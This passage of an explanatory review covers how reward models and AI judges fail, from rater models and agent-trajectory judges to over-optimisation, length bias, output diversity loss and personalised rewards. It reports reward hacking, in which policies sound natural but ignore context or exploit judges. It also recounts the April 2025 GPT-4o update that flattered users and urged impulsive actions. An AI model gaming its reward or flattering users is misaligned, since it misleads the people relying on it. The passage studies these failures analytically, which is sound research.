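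Marklund and Van Roy propose adding the rater's expectation of future reward to the reward in the clip, and learning both from the rater's choices. The mistaken belief then becomes part of the learned expectation, while the learned reward still reflects the treasure. They prove that this recovers the right goals if a reward function can represent the rater's preferences and the rater judges clips by how they imagine the future unfolding. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) make a related proposal in *SP3O*, assuming that a rater only estimates how the policy they are watching would continue, which takes less knowledge than working out the best possible policy.

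Developers could also train the raters to fit the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), showing people each clip's regret or partial return moved their choices towards that quantity, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate either quantity also worked when they then judged the same kind of task. When the task changed, only the training in partial return still worked, probably because regret is harder to calculate.

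The dispute has mattered little for chatbots so far, because they are mostly trained on comparisons of single complete responses. If two complete runs start from the same request and every action has a predictable result, V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is zero, so the two formulas agree. They differ when raters see unfinished work or when a bad decision happens to turn out well.

### Sounding human and losing the thread

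In a conversation, the state that matters is mostly what the two sides have already said. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion chatbot trained at the company NatureSelect and rewarded partly for sounding human. The researchers built two versions of a judge that decides whether a person or a machine wrote a reply. One read only the reply, and the other also read the dialogue before it.

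For the second version, they took conversations between people and replaced the last reply with one from a language model. They also swapped the final user messages of two dialogues while leaving the replies in place, so the judge would have to learn whether a reply fits what came before.

| Judge | Test set | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Reply and dialogue | 89.5% | 31.3% |
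| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |

The judge that ignores the dialogue does better by these numbers. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that training against it led to severe reward hacking, in which the policy sounded natural but stopped making sense in context. They call the judge that reads the dialogue the only viable option for training.

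The hard negatives don't really test this claim. They are strange outputs from an earlier training run, in which the policy had learned to fool a general language model acting as judge. Their wording is odd, so a judge that looks only at wording could detect them. The set contains no natural-sounding replies that ignore the user's last message, which is the failure that appeared in training. The percentages also fit a set of only about 32 items, with one judge getting 29 right and the other 10.

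The gap is still too large to be due to chance, and is a bad sign for the preferred judge. That judge accepted about two thirds of a known set of exploits, so a policy could presumably rediscover them. The comparison of the two judges describes the training outcome without measuring it, so the claim that context helped is plausible but weakly supported. A fairer test would put real human replies into the wrong dialogues and count how often each judge rejects them.

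The other part of the reward was for empathy, where the right reply can change within one conversation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says they like enthusiastic, emotional replies but wants calm, practical help when stressed. Their empathy judge therefore uses recent messages to infer what the user needs before comparing the new reply with a reference reply.

Accuracy again predicted training results poorly. WorldPM, a scalar model with 72 billion parameters, scored 98.0% on the empathy test, while the team's own 32-billion-parameter judge scored 93.3% under a stricter rule that required the right choice with the replies in both orders. But when WorldPM supplied the reward, replies grew until they hit the maximum length. The preferred replies in its training data had typically been longer, so it had learned to favor longer replies, as many reward models for single answers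 do. Scoring each reply against a reference delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, while using the team's judge avoided it.

### Judging a software agent's whole run

A judge shown only the final reply can appear to catch errors it cannot detect. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs to produce 400 trajectories with known labels. Four kinds of fault, like the second payment for the paracetamol, left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge shown only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the fault.

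That looks like partial success, but the judge's input was identical to its input for the correct run, so it must have flagged the correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore measures

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

which is zero here. When the judge saw every step but still had to assess only the reply, discrimination rose to 0.69. When the instructions told it to check each step, it reached 1.00. The faults were artificial and the support desk was simple, so this perfect score probably won't carry over to long, messy runs.

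A software fault can also keep a judge from seeing the whole run. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes software that dropped every structured tool call when it converted agents' records into text for a judge, leaving 53 of the 60 steps under judgement blank. The judges still returned verdicts, and nothing in their answers identified the missing calls.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested how well reward models compare complete agent runs. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of runs, and in each pair the agents used the same tools for the same request. About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by various language models. The rest were deliberately damaged, for example by dropping a requirement or adding a pointless repeat of a failed call. Panels of three language models scored the runs, and a separate check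 had to confirm which run in each pair was better.

| Reward model | Average | Hard planning over several turns | Recovery from errors | Safety refusals | Tools irrelevant or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 69.2% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1% | 47.5% | 67.3% | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.7% |
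| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 66.5% | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% | 65.5% |

No model did well in every category. GPT-5 was the best at judging refusals but no better than guessing on hard planning. The hard planning category has only 73 pairs, so each score there could be off by about 11 points. Skywork's small scalar model had the highest score for error recovery, perhaps because error messages are easy to recognise in the text. Newer models may do better.

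Human disagreement doesn't seem to explain the 70% average. Two people compared 291 of the pairs, and their kappa ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. If they chose each side equally often, they agreed on roughly 86% to 93% of pairs, far more than people usually do on chat answers. However, these figures measure the two people's agreement with each other, not with the benchmark's labels.

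Wang and colleagues found four recurring errors:

- *Stale requirements.* When a user changed the request partway through, weak judges often favoured the run that completed the original plan.
- *Credit for effort.* Judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that simply answered the question.
- *Blind retries.* They tended to reward an agent for trying again, even when it repeated exactly the call that had just failed.
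- *Confused safety priorities.* They preferred "I lack the tools" to a refusal on principle, and often overlooked a harmful last step after a series of helpful ones.

The shopping agent could profit from two of these errors. Paying again after a timeout looks like persistence, and it adds a tool call.

Accuracy also fell as the runs got longer, and several judges dropped below chance when their input exceeded 32,000 tokens (word fragments). The evidence for that drop is weak because very few pairs can have been that long. Even in the category with the longest runs, the average run was about 6,500 tokens. Accuracy fell fastest for judges that read both runs together and more gradually for models that scored each run separately.

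### Robots that score well while failing

A robot reward model typically takes a video and an instruction and scores each frame. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares three such models with human evaluators, who watched robots attempt the same task and rated each attempt from 0 to 100. ReWiND was trained on successful demonstrations, GVL prompts GPT-5 to assess the frames, and Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on estimates of progress.

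The three models ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as people did 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three models still gave it high scores. In another, a robot poured nuts partly off the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

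ReWiND's training objective helps explain this. For a successful video with T frames, the target score for frame t is

t / T

so the frame halfway through has a target of 0.5 whatever it shows. The model can do well by recognising how far along a task looks. Its training also includes shuffled or altered versions of successful videos, with a target of zero, but rearranging a clean pour never produces a spill.

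Some of the drop on tool use could come from the test. It counts every pair with different human ratings, so a pair rated 60 and 61 matters as much as one rated 0 and 100. If attempts at hard tasks tend to get similar ratings, their order is harder to predict. Tian and colleagues also don't report how often two evaluators would agree, so the highest score a reward model could be expected to reach is unknown.

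Tian and colleagues argue that the models lack examples of bad behaviour. A language model can produce bad answers easily, but a robot's failures take time and can break things. Developers also tend to filter failures out of the data they publish, because robots usually learn by imitating experts. To test this, Tian and colleagues put examples of failure into GVL's prompt. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding frame-by-frame scores for those videos improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

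To get those frame-by-frame scores, they had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. The examples therefore included human judgements as well as failures. The experiment didn't test extra examples of good behaviour scored in the same way, so it doesn't isolate the effect of bad ones. The failures also came from the tasks in the test, and a developer can't supply examples of every accident in advance.

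One objection is that the models are mainly limited by what a camera can't capture, such as force and touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge the same behaviour accurately without feeling those forces. Instead of collecting examples of accidents, others would have the reward model output its uncertainty, but it is hard to estimate how often a model wrongly approves failures without any failures to test it on. Another option is to use formal rules that a program can check. These suit a requirement like "don't touch the bowl" better than "put it down carefully", and Tian and colleagues expect them to complement learned rewards.

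Failure examples also need consistent labels. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that pairwise verdicts on robot videos matched human experts better than scores from 1 to 5 did. In their training data, the two kinds of label contradicted each other on 20.15% of pairs. They therefore change the scores as little as possible until none contradicts a verdict. If the verdicts rank four videos from worst to best and their scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the method averages the middle two to 2.5 and rounds both up to 3. This loses some information, since those two videos now have the same score although the verdicts ranked one above the other. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way scored 78.0% overall, about ten points above the best earlier open model.

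## What happens when a model is trained or steered by an incomplete score

Choosing the answer with the highest score favours good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates. A scoring error that would be small and hardly matter in a random answer can therefore be large in the answer a user receives.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a reward model's score for each answer is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. Given two random answers, this model picks the better one 75% of the time, which would be a good result on most tests of open-ended tasks.

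Suppose we sample 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each supplies half of that score, or about 1.25. With a perfect reward model, the chosen answer's quality would average 1.77.

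In general, when both parts follow bell curves with mean 0,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

Sampling 1,000 answers raises the highest score to about 4.6 and the quality of that answer to 2.3. The score overstates quality by more than before, but the selected answer still improves.

Missing context can do more damage, because a preference that the score ignores can run against what the score rewards. Suppose the two parts of the score are general quality g and plainness p. The best of 16 answers then averages 1.25 on each. For a patient who values both equally, its average value is g + p = 2.5. For a doctor who dislikes plainness as much as the patient likes it, the value is g − p = 0, no better than a random answer, however many answers the system samples. If the doctor dislikes plainness twice as much, the value is 1.25 − 2 × 1.25 = −1.25, and more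 sampling makes it worse.

### How quality can rise and then fall

An incomplete score can also lower quality for everyone. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model produces a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) the other 2%. The score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. Suppose the feature is a tone of total confidence, which has the value 1 in the bad answer and 0 in the other two. The good answer then scores 0.54, the mediocre one 0.36 and the bad one 0.64, so the bad answer scores highest whenever it appears.

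| Answers sampled | Chance that the bad answer wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

With up to about four samples, picking the highest-scoring answer mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. With more samples, it mostly picks a bad answer that scores well. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, which means raising the reward score past the point where real quality stops rising or falls.

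Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the small models and used the large one to check the real quality. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, they found

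best-of-N: gain in quality = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d (α − β log d)

where α sets how fast quality climbs at first and β how strongly it bends down later. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α / 2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty worked only like stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the settings.

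The large model gave every answer one fixed score, so there was no disagreement among users and no hidden context. The fall in quality came entirely from imperfect copying of that model's scores. Gao and colleagues point out that any mismatch between the labels and what people want would lower quality further.

Later research found similar curves with other training methods and rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. Yang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with checklist rewards when they tested rubric dropout.

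The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so the outcome depends on whether the errors favour answers that optimisation can reach.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels during training should help, though each round should add less than the one before. Gao and colleagues calculate that if α and β stay the same, k rounds add β · d · log k to the final quality, so the second round adds 0.69 βd and the fifth adds 0.22 βd. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a study of repeated retraining that also found shrinking gains.

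### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, the true qualities of answers are independent draws from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest, so the most a policy can gain is roughly the expected maximum of 2M draws. That grows like √(log M). A policy held within a KL distance K of its starting point can't gain more than about √(2K) standard deviations either. Together these limits give

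gain ∝ √( min( log M, K ) )

so the leash should lengthen only as fast as log M.

To test this, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs. They then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those pairs and sampled up to 8,192 answers per test prompt. With the smallest model and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. It does rule out growth in proportion to M, which explained 57.1% of the variation, or √M, which explained 80.3%.

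Either way, the returns from more comparisons diminish quickly, since √(log M) rises only about 40% as M grows from 600 to 300,000. The 600 comparisons came from two prompts, so part of the measured improvement may come from a wider range of prompts rather than more labels. As in the 2022 experiments, one model supplied all the labels, so these results don't show how much more data could help when users want different things.

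### Length and flattery

Long answers are often the first sign of over-optimisation that users notice. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised policies in other experiments wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. A reward model that has learned length as a shortcut can keep giving longer answers higher scores, even far beyond the lengths it was trained on. Correcting for length may not be enough, since a length correction in the 2024 study of direct preference optimisation did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

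Flattery can arise in the same way. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its account of the update, OpenAI says it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company considers these clicks often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers.

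The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how an answer seemed at the time. Someone with a bad headache who is told that two extra tablets are fine may click thumbs-up hours before any harm appears. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

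The checks before launch had a similar gap. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but the trial measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are close to what the new signal rewarded. Other evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day, finishing about 24 hours later.

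The company's account is an early assessment without figures, and it doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. It is good evidence that the clicks can push a model towards flattery, but weaker evidence that they caused most of this episode.

### A reward that spread beyond its setting

Even when a reward model is given the right context, the policy can carry what it learns into other contexts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

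The main source of the goblin mentions was a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that users could choose. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used this personality, but they contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

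OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Some model-written answers then became training examples for later models, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the same habit.

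The parallel rise is strong evidence that the behavior spread, although OpenAI doesn't report a run with only the reward removed. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. If a model rewarded for giving doctors technical answers started giving them to patients too, the change would be much harder to notice.

### Answers that become alike

Human labels can also favour conventional answers, and a reward model that learns the labels perfectly will learn that preference too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model (one that has only been pretrained) assigns a higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct.

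Reinforcement learning can amplify this taste. Suppose it adds a × log(reference probability) to the reward. Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives

policy ∝ reference^(1 + a/c) × e^(quality / c)

A starting model might produce two equally good openings for a poem, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If a is 0.1 and c is 0.05, the exponent is 3 and the split becomes 77% to 23%. If c is 0.02 instead, the exponent is 6 and the more common opening appears 92% of the time.

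Preference training isn't the only cause of lost variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

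| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation training, especially in the Think version, whose imitation examples came from only two other models. Preference training accounted for about a third of the loss in the Instruct version. The reinforcement learning stage of the two full versions used checkable rewards, so the table doesn't show how much variety a learned reward model would remove at that stage.

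Sixteen stories sampled from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for either finished version. The vocabulary of the Think version's stories became more varied even as their content converged. An LLM judge still preferred the finished versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge compared stories in pairs, so it couldn't penalise a model for giving many readers much the same story. By contrast, *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a 2025 study by West and Potts in which base models did better than aligned ones on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing.

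Models from different companies may also be converging. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests from real users and reported that they often produced similar ideas in slightly different words. It also found that reward models and LLM judges matched human ratings poorly when answers were similar in overall quality but appealed to different people.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute part of this. Their re-analysis contradicts the original study's best-known example, that metaphors for time fell into two clusters. They also object to its baseline, which compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because any two answers to the same prompt will share a lot. Some similarity remained beyond that baseline, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

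Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured diversity. Karouzos and colleagues therefore seem to conclude too much when they say that the loss of diversity can't be fixed at the time of use alone. The main change they tried was to switch off the model's written reasoning.

### When a user asks for the other view

A narrow default would matter less if users could override it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether they still can after one-sided training. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always favouring one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. They covered six values and trained towards each side in a separate run.

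Models trained by imitation soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics missing from the training data. At first they could still take either side on request, but as training went on they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instructions said. Preference optimisation and RLHF had the same effect, and it was worse when there were looser limits on how far the models could move from their starting point. When the models answered in their own words, they kept the ability to take either side for longer, but it eventually declined too.

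Most of the failures occurred because the models could no longer recognise which answer expressed the requested view. Refusal explained only a small share. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default view mostly unchanged, so a developer may be able to keep a preferred default without giving up the alternatives.

If the same thing happens with technical detail, a policy trained on a score that always favours plain answers could get worse at helping even a doctor who states their job. But the experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial training mixes many objectives. It therefore demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how strong it is in deployed chatbots.

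Dierking and colleagues also propose setting a target for how often each view should appear, then maximising reward within that constraint. In their experiments, this raised the reward for one value and brought the mix of views on another closer to its target. Developers would still have to choose the target.

### Whether accuracy predicts the text people receive

In the example with three answers, the reward model is right on 92% of comparisons between two different answers, because nearly all of these pair the good answer with the mediocre one. But when it picks the best of 100 sampled answers, it picks the bad one 87% of the time. The reward model with independent errors is right on only 75% of pairs, yet its choice always improves with more samples. Pairwise accuracy is an average over all the answers in a test, so it can be high even when the model is wrong about the few top-scoring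 answers that determine the result of optimisation.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, examined this problem for personalised reward models, including LoRe, VPL and PAL. Training a separate policy for each user would cost too much, so they used *reward-guided decoding*, which steers one shared language model as it writes. At each step, every likely next token gets

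score = log( probability of the token ) + λ · r(text so far with that token, for this user)

and the system picks the highest. The number λ sets how strongly the reward steers.

The researchers first checked whether this combined score ranked a user's preferred answer above the rejected one. On Reddit summaries, where users had simple style preferences, LoRe ranked 82.6% of pairs correctly alone and about 81% when combined with the language model. A shared reward model reached about 60% in the same combination. But a simple method with a small network for each user fell from 76.8% alone to between 50% and 55% when combined, below the language model without any reward. Across methods, the rank correlation between accuracy alone and accuracy in combination was only 0.08 to 0.31.

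On the PRISM ratings dataset, the shared reward model scored 77.9% and the personalised ones 52.8% to 74.3%. These figures use one comparison for each of 139 new users, so sampling error alone is about seven points either way. On all the new users' comparisons, the shared model scored 64.5% and the personalised ones 49.1% to 62.7%. None of the personalised models beat the shared one, but the best, a method called PReF, was less than two points behind on this larger set.

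These results also cast doubt on the 71.0% that LoRe's developers reported for new PRISM users. Rezk and colleagues say the released code doesn't reproduce that figure because of a problem in how the data was prepared. Their own version scored 56.5% to 60.3%, but it used a much smaller model and didn't start from the Skywork reward model, as the original did.

#### Comparing the output with what users wrote

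To test the generated text directly, the researchers built Pref-LaMP, in which a system reads a research paper's abstract and writes a title in the author's style. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the author's real one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter language model. The last column shows how each reward model judged the titles it had helped to write against unguided ones.

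| Method | Accuracy on pairs | Word overlap with the real title | Win rate by its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| Shared, averaging the scores of all tokens | 84.7% | 38.9 | 84.4% |
| GenARM (shared, trained to score each token) | 83.9% | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.1 | 96.3% |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
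| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 | 48.4% |
| No guidance | – | 45.5 | – |
| Random examples from the user in the prompt | – | 47.4 | – |
| Relevant examples from the user in the prompt | – | 48.9 | – |

The shared model and LoRe differ by almost 20 points in accuracy, but their titles overlapped equally with the real ones. By its own scoring, GenARM won on 99.8% of titles, although they matched the real ones slightly less well than unguided titles did. As in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o, a measure close to the training signal couldn't detect what that signal had missed.

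Putting relevant examples of the user's past choices in the prompt worked best for language models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. For models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion, the best reward-guided methods did better, presumably because such small models don't use examples well.

#### How far the result reaches

The reward models had only 0.5 billion parameters on PRISM and Pref-LaMP, and even fewer on the Reddit summaries. Larger ones might capture personal taste better. Most were also trained to score complete answers, while guided decoding requires them to score an unfinished title after every token. GenARM, whose training was designed for token-by-token scoring, did no better, but it is only one method and is not personalised.

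The near-identical overlaps may also mean that the rewards hardly affected the writing. The shared model and LoRe were within 0.03 points of each other at all four sizes of language model. If λ was small, decoding with either one would mostly have selected the token the language model already rated most probable. In that case, the guidance was too weak to test the reward models, and the result is not evidence that accurate reward models guide badly.

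The task leaves little room for personal taste. The rejected titles belong to other papers with similar abstracts, so a reward model can often choose correctly based on which title fits the research. This would explain why shared models reached 85% without any information about the user. A good title that uses different words also scores low on word overlap, and authors' title styles probably vary less than people's preferences for advice or stories.

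The study therefore gives good reason not to choose a reward model for guided decoding by its accuracy alone. It provides less evidence about policies trained on a reward, because it didn't train any. Ma and colleagues did train policies for Personalized RewardBench, but with too few reward models to settle whether the same holds for them. The survey on reward hacking describes generative reward models that did better in validation when they wrote out their reasoning, but lost much of that advantage in policy training and often fell behind.

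A policy in training keeps producing answers unlike those in the original test, so developers could learn more by regularly having people compare its current highest-scoring answers with ordinary ones. In the example with three answers, comparing best-of-100 winners with random answers would quickly reveal the problem that the 92% accuracy figure did not show.
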